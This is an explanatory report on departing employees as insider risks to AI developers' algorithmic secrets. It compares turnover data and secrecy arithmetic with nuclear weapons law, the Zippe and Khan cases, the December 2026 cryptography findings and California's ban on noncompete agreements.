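# Departing employees as insiders at AI developers

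## Who counts as a departing insider, and how many there are

A departing insider, or leaver, is an employee or contractor who has had authorised access to an organisation's systems, sites or information and is about to leave, is serving notice or has already left. Most leavers do not harm their former employer. Leavers interest security staff and courts because an employer can disable their badges and accounts but cannot take back what they have learned.

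The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have to protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the file containing them has a working copy of the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods, settings and findings that make training or running a model better or cheaper. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them.

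*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, lists 44 routes by which such secrets can get out. Some need no hacking, only a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Experts consulted for the study rated approaches through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from the weakest to the strongest. The study also reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. That figure covers the whole field, which published much of its work in those years, so no single company's secrets account for a gain that large. It still gives a sense of how much computing power a year's lead in methods can save.

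### Has access, or had access

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly enough to include former employees. Its *Defining Insider Threats* applies the term to anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, including its staff, buildings, data and computer networks. "Had" covers past access, and "knowledge" covers people who have no access at all. CISA's examples include people who develop a product and know the secrets that make it valuable, which reasonably describes AI researchers.

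CISA uses "insider threat" for the potential that an insider will use access or understanding to do harm, on purpose or through carelessness, so an insider is not necessarily a threat. On the same page, CISA also gives a narrower definition for its parent department, which leaves out "understanding" and requires that the insider do the harm with "authorized access". Read strictly, this definition again excludes former employees, who have no authorised access to misuse once their accounts are closed.

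Other guidance defines insiders more narrowly, as people who currently have access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines an insider as an individual with authorised access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the risk reports that new laws in California and New York require of AI developers, defines insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access. It recommends that each company state roughly how many people are at each tier of access, meaning those who can query an internal model, those who can retrain it and those who can access its weights. A company could complete such a report without counting engineers who had access to the weights but left for a competitor a few months before.

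CISA first issued its guide to insider threats in 2020, as Infosecurity Magazine noted, and its September 2026 revision pays more attention to departing employees. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) mentions involuntary separations among the new material. That addition covers employees who are dismissed, but researchers who move between AI companies mostly resign, often on good terms and after receiving a better offer.

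### The design basis threat, and why a leaver fits it badly

Nuclear regulators use a design basis threat, which is a written description of the attackers that a site's protection must be able to defeat. It covers insiders as well as outsiders, according to IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*. Under IAEA guidance on writing these documents, government agencies collect intelligence and records of past incidents, discard what is not credible, and describe the remaining threats by the number of attackers, their skills, weapons and tools, and how much help they have from inside. The site's operator turns that description into attack scenarios, designs its protection against them and tests the result. The state has to plan for threats that are too severe for an operator to handle alone, which are called "beyond the design basis".

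The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) lists three advantages insiders have over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. It sorts hostile insiders by what they are willing to do. A passive insider only gives information to another attacker, and would probably stop if discovery became likely. An active insider, who may be violent or non-violent, might disable an alarm, open a door, or carry material out in small amounts over months. The guide separately describes unwitting insiders, whom an attacker uses without their noticing, for instance through a malicious link in an email. At an AI developer, a passive insider might tell an outside group how the company guards its weights, and an active one might copy them.

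A leaver fits the category of passive insider poorly, despite having knowledge to give and no means to act. Access and authority end on a known date, but the employer cannot revoke the third advantage, knowledge. The IAEA's terms conflict here. It allows that an insider may have only one of the three advantages, but its definition requires authorised access, and it calls every other attacker external. By that definition, an engineer becomes an outsider when their account closes, even though they know as much as they did the day before.

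Former employees also lack the passive insider's reason for caution. Colleagues or monitoring software may notice a current employee passing on information, but a former employee who explains a training method at a whiteboard in a new office leaves no trace on the old employer's systems. Most importantly, the design basis threat assumes a deliberate attack, whereas a former employee can pass on a secret without meaning any harm, by steering a new team away from an idea that failed at the previous company. The law determines where good practice ends and a protected secret begins, and California's law matters most because so many of the companies are there.

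AI developers make statements that resemble a design basis threat, and they are candid about its limits. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's security standards, because stopping them would take more investment than the company had yet managed. In nuclear terms, a capable employee who works with a foreign intelligence service is therefore beyond the design basis. An ordinary leaver, who has no foreign sponsor and perhaps no bad intention, poses a different problem, which depends on what he or she takes.

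### What a leaver can carry

Files are the simplest case. They include weights, source code, documents and datasets kept on a laptop, phone or private cloud account. Nearly every technical control works on them. A company can limit who may download what, record each transfer, block external drives, take back equipment and close accounts on the last day. Much current effort goes into this kind of protection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Two of the ten measures it ranks highest for importance are hardware protections, one for weights, code and data while a machine is using them and one for weights alone, and none of the ten deals with people who have left.

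Remembered specifics, the particular facts a person can carry in their head, are harder. They include the proportions in which a company mixes its sources of training data, the setting at which a large training run stopped crashing, and the experiment that used weeks of computing time and showed nothing. In a May 2026 post, *How useful is the information you get*, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives real examples, each short enough to pass on in one sentence. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. He thinks OpenAI's staff also knew long before others that simply scaling up one kind of training for AI agents would not bring massive gains.

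No exit procedure can remove such a fact from memory, so an employer has to act earlier, by limiting who learns it, or later, through contracts and the law. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, which means telling each person only the secrets their work requires. The IAEA gives nuclear operators the same advice. The measures at the lower of RAND's five security levels are close to ordinary good practice in industry, but those at the top two include isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such limits hinder research, which depends on people talking to each other. After someone leaves, employers can rely on secrecy agreements and trade secret law, and some also pay the person to wait before starting the next job, while their knowledge becomes less current. Nuclear weapons workers have a lifelong duty of secrecy.

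People disagree about how much these specifics are worth. Shlegeris guessed that joining an AI company would help his own work about as much as knowing now what well-connected outsiders will know in 2.5 months. He said he was not very sure of this, and he was considering information that helps make AI safe, not information with commercial value. He thought the companies had little "secret sauce", because models with freely downloadable weights trail closed ones by only a little. One commenter could not reconcile this with his own impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public, while far more information leaks between companies. If the commenter is right, the most important leaks are between rivals, and people who change jobs are an obvious channel for them.

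Knowledge of the employer's defences is a separate category, though the same person may well have both. A security engineer knows which transfers trigger an alert, who reviews the logs, how long the review takes, and which old system was never updated. This knowledge is useful to a thief or a foreign intelligence service, but a rival company has no lawful use for it. The employer can make some of it useless by changing encryption keys, passwords and access codes when someone leaves, as the IAEA tells operators to do. The rest goes out of date only as the employer rebuilds its defences, and employers do not redesign a monitoring system every time an engineer resigns. Secrecy agreements also cover this knowledge, but they will not deter someone who already intends to help a thief.

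The rest is general skill, such as the ability to debug a training run, judge which experiments are worth running on a thousand chips, and write fast code for those chips. Workers may lawfully use this skill in their next job, and it is usually why they were offered the job. Security controls should not restrict it. An employer who wants to keep it can pay more, offer more computing power or make the work better. In practice, general skill is hard to separate from confidential information, because a good researcher's judgement depends partly on remembered specifics. Someone who has a feeling that an idea will fail may have seen it fail at their previous employer.

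### How many leave, and where they go

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the most detailed recent count, by the British data company Zeki Data. Zeki used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research and machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff, but not managers, executives, interns, customer-facing roles or non-technical staff. Zeki acknowledges that public sources may undercount the people in these roles. The exclusions also matter for secrecy, because a research director who knows the whole plan may be missing from the data.

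Zeki's main measure is the ratio of arrivals to departures. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, which was not over when Zeki compiled the data, it hired about two. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

These ratios depend on how fast a company hires as well as how many people leave, so a fast-growing company can have a high ratio even if many people quit. The share of staff who leave is more useful to a security team, and it can be estimated from the ratio and the company's growth. If headcount grows in a year by a fraction *g*, and the company hires *k* people for each one who leaves, departures equal *g*/(*k* − 1) of the headcount at the start of the year. Zeki puts annual growth in research and engineering staff at roughly 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic.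 With the 2025 ratios, this gives about 21 departures for every 100 people on the staff in January at OpenAI, and about 7 at Anthropic. The estimate is rough, because the growth figures appear to be averages over several years, while the ratios cover only 2025. It does suggest that Anthropic's ratio of 22 to 1 owes a lot to fast hiring, and that people leave steadily even there.

Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's count, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In total, 60% joined these three direct competitors, and some of the rest joined other rivals.

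Two of the best-known moves came within a day of each other in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) reports that Shazeer had also left Google in October 2021 to found Character.AI and returned in August 2024. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper to Anthropic soon after. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have now left DeepMind.

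Some people also return to a company they left. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from the summer of 2026, describes the leading AI companies as a single, tightly connected ecosystem. Its main example is Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and who was now, according to The Information, rejoining OpenAI. Someone who does this is a former insider of two companies at once, and must keep each company's secrets from the other. Fletcher and Vu Khan mapped a network of such careers, covering about 60 named people and 40 organisations, and found it small and dense, with OpenAI at the centre. They chose prominent people, so their network cannot show how often ordinary engineers move.

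An older source for the rate of leaving is SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. It published two-year retention rates of 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) misstated the definition, describing Anthropic's 80% as the retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years", which would include people who had started the month before and had hardly had time to quit. SignalFire counted people hired at least two years earlier and checked whether each was still there at the end of the second year, which is the measure needed to calculate a rate of leaving.

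SignalFire's data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always update. The analysis covers 2023 and 2024, before the most intense competition for researchers, and includes all employees, even recruiters and lawyers. The Meta figure is for the whole company, because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page, and SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek as too young. Two-year retention of 67% implies that about 18% of staff leave each year, and 80% implies about 11%, compared with 21% and 7% in the estimates from Zeki's data. Both methods are crude, and they cover different populations and years, but they rank the two companies in the same order and give broadly similar rates.

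### The arithmetic of a shared secret

If *n* people at a company know an algorithmic secret, how likely is at least one of them to leave within a year?

Let *r* be the two-year retention rate. If people leave at a steady rate, the chance that one person stays for one year is the square root of *r*, because staying two years means staying one year twice. If they also decide independently of each other, the chance that all *n* stay for the year is that square root multiplied by itself *n* times, which is *r*^(*n*/2). The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − *r*^(*n*/2). With SignalFire's rates:

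| Company | Two-year retention | One given person leaves within a year | At least one of 5 leaves | At least one of 20 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 43% | 89% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 46% | 92% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% | 67% | 99% |

Better retention only slightly lowers the risk that someone in a large group will leave within the year. For a group of twenty, moving from OpenAI's retention rate to Anthropic's reduces that risk from 98% to 89%. Cutting the group to five, at Anthropic's rate, reduces it to 43%. For a better than even chance that nobody leaves within the year, the group can have at most six members at 80% retention and at most three at 67%. Few sizeable research projects restrict knowledge to three people, which is why compartmentalisation is hard to practise.

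The formula counts every departure, including one to a university or a long holiday. A rough correction for DeepMind is to count only the 60% of leavers who went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The chance that at least one of twenty people joins one of those three within a year is then about 77%, though this figure combines Zeki's data on destinations with SignalFire's rate and is indicative at best. The formula also does not account for whether the leaver tells anyone the secret or whether it is still valuable. If the secret loses its value after six months, the exponent becomes *n*/4, and the chance for a group of twenty falls to 67% at Anthropic's rate and 86% at OpenAI's.

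The assumption that people leave at a steady rate is also doubtful. SignalFire measured people in their first two years at a company, but those who know the most important secrets may have been there for ten years. They may be more settled than new staff, but rivals also bid hardest for them, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

Researchers leave in groups, so the most damaging assumption is that their departures are independent. Jumper's colleagues followed him. Nolan cites Reuters's sources as saying that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, brought 20 people from OpenAI into Thinking Machines before she announced the company in February 2025. Fletcher and Vu Khan report that three of its founding group returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. People who leave together usually do so to found a company, though evidently not always.

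If the twenty people in the example, still at 80% retention, work in four teams of five and each team stays or leaves as a unit, the chance that anyone leaves within the year drops from 89% to 36%. The chance that five or more leave rises from about 5% to the same 36%. Real departures lie somewhere between fully independent and fully team-based, so the table probably overstates how often people who know a secret leave and understates how many leave together when they do.

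Compartmentalisation is meant to give each person only one part of a method, so that a single leaver takes only a fragment. It protects less when colleagues leave together, because five people who built a training system and then join the same rival can combine the parts they know. The easiest boundaries to draw are between teams, since colleagues on one project have to share what they know, but the members of a team often leave together.

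## The nuclear weapons workforce and its lifelong duty of secrecy

The United States has spent eighty years trying to keep nuclear weapon designs secret while thousands of people who know parts of them change jobs and retire. Its weapons laboratories investigate people before letting them in, and they compartmentalise information far more strictly than AI developers do. The biggest difference, though, is a secrecy law that still applies after employees leave, for as long as the information stays secret.

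### From hiring to exit

The Department of Energy owns the laboratories, and contractors run them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*) requires each contractor to agree in writing to deny people access to Restricted Data, the Act's term for nuclear secrets, until federal investigators have reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty". The department then decides whether giving the person access would endanger national security. If the investigators doubt someone's loyalty, the FBI takes over the investigation. Access to more important data requires a more thorough investigation.

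The highest Energy Department clearance, known as Q, normally goes only to US citizens. It makes a person eligible to see secret material, but whoever holds a document must also judge that the person needs it for their work, a rule known as need-to-know. An engineer who works on detonators may hold a Q clearance for thirty years without learning how the rest of the warhead works.

Workers who can reach nuclear explosives or large quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium must also join the Human Reliability Program, as must some who know the weak points in the systems protecting them. Supervisors, managers, medical staff and security officials review each member every year, and members take random drug and alcohol tests. The reviewers look for changes since the first investigation, such as heavy drinking, a psychological problem or odd behaviour at work. The reviews and tests end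 when the person leaves the job.

Departing workers attend a security debriefing and sign a termination statement. They confirm that they have returned all classified material, promise not to reveal what they know without permission, and acknowledge the criminal penalties. Most signed a standard federal non-disclosure agreement years earlier, which binds them during their employment and at all times afterwards. The debriefing adds little to these duties, and the Atomic Energy Act applies even to someone who refuses to sign. In practice, the debriefing serves to remind workers of their duties and to provide evidence against anyone who later claims not to have known about them.

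According to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2282b*, a contractor can also face a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation if its employee breaks the rules for protecting Restricted Data. An AI developer that loses a secret through carelessness suffers the commercial loss but pays no comparable fine.

International guidance is less helpful on departing employees, because the IAEA stops counting them as insiders once their access ends. National law governs what former employees may tell other people.

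### What makes nuclear information restricted

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* reproduces the legal definition of the term, which covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes anything the government has declassified or removed from the category.

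Restricted Data is defined by its subject matter. Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protection, but nuclear information is protected from the start, until an official decides to release it. Wikipedia's article *Restricted Data* describes the common reading of this rule, that atomic energy information is "born classified" even if no government agency created it. Under that reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home would have produced a government secret.

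The courts have hardly tested whether the Atomic Energy Act can silence someone who was never an insider. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had never held a clearance and said he had used public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question. Former employees have a weaker argument against the Act, because they accepted the duty of secrecy in exchange for access.

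Congress went this far because people believed nuclear weapons were so much more destructive than other weapons that only extraordinary measures would slow their spread, according to *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a guide to spotting unmarked nuclear secrets. A history of US classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the 1954 Act and its 1946 predecessor as the only US statutes up to that time to set up a programme for restricting information.

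The duty of secrecy outlasts the job because it attaches to the information. Under the declassification provisions in govinfo's text of the Atomic Energy Act, data stay restricted until the government finds that publishing them would pose no undue risk. For data on the military use of atomic weapons, the Energy and Defense Departments have to agree, and the president settles any disagreement. The restriction has no expiry date and does not change when a person who knows the data retires. The same part of the Act tells officials to keep reviewing what they can release and to encourage the exchange of scientific information, so Congress did not want secrecy for its own sake. Since 2013 the government has also been able to return some weapon design information to the restricted category after removing it.

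The Act's main criminal provisions, in the sections that govinfo and govinfo reproduce, carry very different penalties:

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Passing on Restricted Data | Intent to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2274(b) | Passing on Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it for those ends | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
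| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2276 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying documents and other items | The same intent as in 2274(a) | Life in prison, a $20,000 fine, or both |
| 2277 | Passing on Restricted Data, as a present or former insider | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that the data are restricted and the recipient unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

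Section 2277 explicitly covers former staff, since it applies to anyone "being or having been" a government employee, a contractor or a contractor's employee. Prosecutors do not have to show that the person meant any harm, but the maximum penalty is a fine smaller than many AI researchers earn in a month. Section 2274 carries heavier penalties and applies to anyone. It covers "information" as well as documents, which seems broad enough to include what a person remembers. Prosecutors can bring a case under sections 2274 to 2276 up to ten years after the offence, so someone who retired in 1990 could still be prosecuted for an offence committed today.

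Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni worked as a physicist at Los Alamos from 1979 to 1988. Twenty years after leaving, he offered to help Venezuela build a nuclear weapon and gave a 132-page document to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Venezuela was not involved. Mascheroni pleaded guilty in 2013 to charges that included communicating Restricted Data, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. His conviction shows that the duty of secrecy can be enforced decades after an employee leaves. It is weak evidence of how often people break that duty, because the FBI caught him in a sting.

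The Act separately requires the nuclear regulator to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of details of a licensed site's security plans, procedures and equipment, if disclosure would make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. The regulator must impose no more restriction than the danger requires. AI developers have to rely on secrecy agreements to protect the same sort of information about their own defences.

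### Where a weapons designer can go

Few employers can lawfully use what a weapons designer knows. The US weapons complex has eight main sites: the laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, four production sites, and the former test site in Nevada. Different contractors run them, but the government owns them all and is the only customer. Parts of the armed forces and some defence contractors also need Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act allows the president to share weapon design information with an ally that has already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons, which in practice has meant Britain.

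Turnover therefore matters less at the weapons laboratories than at an AI developer. If people left Los Alamos as fast as they leave OpenAI, a group of twenty who shared a secret would almost certainly lose someone within a year, by the arithmetic of the previous section. But a designer who moved to Livermore would take the secret to another cleared site with the same rules, and one who moved to a bank would have no use for it there. The laboratories do lose programmers and engineers to technology companies, but those companies want their general skills, such as running simulations on supercomputers, and gain nothing from the weapon designs.

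The difficulty of getting weapons material limits the harm a departing weapons designer can do at least as much as the law does. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant, or a smaller one with very determined operators. Almost no one could therefore make use of a designer's knowledge. An AI researcher's knowledge takes a great deal of computing power to use, but the companies most likely to hire that researcher already have it.

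These differences support the view that the nuclear workforce is not closely comparable to employees who leave AI developers. But that view fits the United States, where one government controls the secrets and every employer that can lawfully use them, much better than it fits the people who took nuclear knowledge to another country.

### What Zippe remembered and what Khan copied

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, became a prisoner of the Soviet Union at the end of the Second World War. From 1946 he worked there under the physicist Max Steenbeck, in a group of German-speaking scientists developing a centrifuge to enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules drift outwards. The operator can then draw off gas richer in the lighter kind of uranium that a bomb or reactor needs. The group's machine had a thin rotor that spun on a needle, and a magnet steadied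 the top without touching it.

Before releasing the group, the Soviet authorities moved it to Kyiv and kept it on unclassified work so that its knowledge would go out of date. They did not let Zippe take any papers home in 1956. At a scientific meeting in Amsterdam the following year, he realised that Western researchers were well behind what he had already built. He then went to the University of Virginia, where the US Atomic Energy Commission paid for the work, and by 1960 he had reconstructed the machine from memory. European engineers developed the design further, and its descendants now enrich much of the world's uranium.

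Zippe's case is the strongest evidence that confiscating documents can fail completely, but he had advantages that most departing employees lack. He had spent about a decade on a small machine with few parts, and he had helped to invent it, so he knew the reason for each design choice. In Virginia he built only single machines, and others needed years of engineering to link thousands of them into a plant. A waiting period makes a secret stale only if other people make progress in the meantime, and his failed because nobody in the West had caught up.

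US officials wanted Zippe to stay, but to continue his work he would have had to become a citizen and work in secret. He declined and returned to Europe, while the United States classified further work on centrifuges and pressed its allies to do the same.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, relied much more on documents. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo, translating secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch, although his clearance should not have allowed it. India tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help.

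Khan's colleague Frits Veerman grew suspicious and told his superiors. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in late 1975. That December he went to Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday, and did not come back. He had copies of centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. The list may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could not yet make many of the parts and could now buy them from the same companies. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

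In 1983, a Dutch court convicted A. Q. Khan in his absence for letters he wrote after leaving his job in the Netherlands, in which he tried to obtain more secrets. An appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons. By then he was running an enrichment plant for Pakistan, which had no intention of handing him over.

Khan's employer could have prevented much of what he did through ordinary security, by keeping him out of the secret rooms, watching what he copied and acting faster on Veerman's warning. None of those measures would have worked on Zippe, who took no documents when he left. Khan also needed more than documents. He had worked with centrifuge metals for three years and understood the drawings, and someone without that experience would have had a much harder time turning them into working machines. For an AI developer, Khan's case supports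 strict controls on files in the months before a departure, but Zippe's shows why such controls cannot be enough.

Both men also had the backing of a state that wanted the technology and could pay for a programme. An AI researcher who joins a rival needs no foreign government, because the new employer is willing and well equipped from the first day.

### Paying people to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income, and governments worried that some would sell their knowledge. In 1992 Russian security officers stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. That year the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists for civilian research. The US Energy Department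 ran its own programmes with the same aim.

Western grants seem to have helped keep Russian weapons scientists from working for other states, though it is hard to say how much. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those who had received Western grants were less willing. However, survey answers may not predict who would emigrate, and scientists who win grants may differ from those who do not. The US Energy Department's programme also had trouble identifying the people it was meant to hold back. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2007 that more than half of the scientists paid under the projects it reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience.

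Some expertise spread anyway. The IAEA reported in 2011 that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, officially to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, and had also lectured on the physics of explosions. A member state told the agency that he had spent much of his career working on related technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Press reports identified him as a veteran of the Soviet programme, and the man they named denied helping Iran with weapons. Making diamonds this way and building a nuclear bomb both involve shaping an explosion, and the physics is much the same, so even in the nuclear field it can be hard to separate general skill from protected secrets.

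These programmes paid Soviet weapons scientists to protect secrets that the law could no longer protect. AI developers can do the same, and have far more money. But equally rich competitors want the same people, whereas most of the Soviet scientists had no good offers.

### The conditions AI developers lack

No US statute makes AI methods secret because of their subject matter. A company can use trade secret law, which in serious cases carries prison sentences, but it must first show that it took reasonable steps to protect the information. It can also decide not to enforce its rights, or settle a lawsuit for money. Los Alamos has no such choice with Restricted Data, a category that Congress created and only the government can change. An AI law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would also come late, because researchers have already published so much of the field.

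AI developers also lack a general system of government clearances. They can check references and criminal records, but they cannot have the FBI investigate a new employee's loyalty. Many of their researchers are foreign citizens, who would normally be ineligible for a Q clearance. The third condition, a small number of lawful employers, is also missing. Several well-funded competitors can use an AI researcher's knowledge, as can any start-up that raises enough money for computing power.

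A nuclear-style system would slow AI developers' research and exclude many of the best people. It would also give the government, which is a large customer of these companies and sometimes their opponent in court, a say in whom they employ. That is a lot to give up for most algorithmic secrets, which protect a commercial lead of a few months. The case for such a system is stronger for a discovery that could harm the public directly, such as the one the companies announced in late 2026.

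### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government, and they considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. Newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers do not have these weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the end of June 2027.

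They described their precautions in one sentence. They have "restricted access to these findings", tightened security around their most capable models, and will not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They did not say how many people have access or how they chose them. Withholding the dates suggests they worry about small clues, perhaps because a date would help an outsider guess which model made the discovery and how much work it took.

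Knowledge of the problem already extends beyond the two companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet share the details. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most common methods, could be at risk. Prince may know far less than the researchers do, but each briefing adds to the number of people who know something about the problem and will one day change jobs.

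*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause their cryptography work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, is now considering stricter rules, according to a Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency may require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and may ask to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

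In 1978 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said he wanted the kind of authority over cryptography research that the Energy Department had over atomic energy. Congress never granted it. The Atomic Energy Act lets officials restrict information only where a law gives them that power, and its definition of Restricted Data does not cover mathematics. The NSA's main difficulty is therefore legal. The government can attach conditions to its own classified information and to contracts, but a private company's discovery about prime numbers or curves does not automatically become a state secret.

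Clearances would also divide the companies' staff by citizenship. Geo News quotes an unnamed source who warned that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work, much as Zippe would have been if he had stayed in Virginia without becoming a citizen. The companies would have to seek exemptions or restrict key research to Americans. A foreign researcher shut out this way would still remember the findings and would have a new reason to leave.

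Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued on a podcast that the government is right to decide who sees such work. Soghoian is probably right that a monopoly won't last, but a delay of some months would still be useful because the secret becomes less dangerous with each system that moves to the new standards. Whether secrecy can delay others that long depends partly on how close they are. One of the sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

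Someone is quite likely to leave during the move. If twenty people at each company know the details, and they leave at the rates used in the previous section, the chance that at least one leaves before the end of June 2027 is about 73% at Anthropic and 90% at OpenAI. With five people at each company, the chance falls to about 28% and 44%. The group sizes are guesses, and people trusted with such a discovery may be less inclined to leave than others. But the rest of the internet will probably take longer than these two companies to change its encryption, which gives more time for someone to leave.

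No public document from either company explains what obligations members of these teams have after they leave. The joint statement does not mention departing staff, and neither do the NSA's proposals as Reuters describes them. The researchers presumably signed ordinary secrecy agreements, and those who received classified government briefings would have signed the federal agreement too. Trade secret law may also apply, but it is poorly suited to this case because it protects information whose secrecy has economic value to its owner, and it allows anyone to make the same discovery independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI have just done. A former team member who described a weakness to a new employer might face a breach of contract claim from the old one, while a former weapons designer who did the equivalent could go to prison.

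## California's law on leaving for a rival

Few AI researchers hold state secrets, so what they may do after resigning depends mainly on contracts and civil law. In most US states, employers can enforce noncompete agreements, which temporarily bar departing employees from working for or founding a competitor, if the duration and geographic area are reasonable. *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Seyfarth, explains that these agreements are void in California. Courts there do not shorten a noncompete to a reasonable length or consider the employer's reasons for wanting one, and since 2024 it has been illegal for employers to include one in a contract.

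### Void, however narrow

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", apart from a few listed exceptions. The contract is void only "to that extent", so the rest, including any secrecy terms, stays in force. The rule dates from 1872. Until then, the state's courts upheld reasonable restraints, as courts in most states still do.

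In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the Supreme Court of California settled how strictly to read the section. Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. His 1997 contract allowed him to work as an accountant anywhere, including for one of his clients. But he could not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served for 18 months after leaving, or solicit any client of the office for 12 months. When Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the bank HSBC agreed to buy his group and offered him a job. Andersen would lift the restrictions only if he gave up his legal claims against the firm. He refused, Andersen dismissed him, HSBC withdrew its offer, and he sued.

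Andersen argued that the statute forbids only contracts that shut a person out of a profession entirely. Federal judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had accepted an exception for narrow restraints. The California Supreme Court refused to adopt it, reasoning that the legislature could have limited the ban to unreasonable restraints if it had wanted to. Justice Kennard agreed on this point, though she dissented on another issue.

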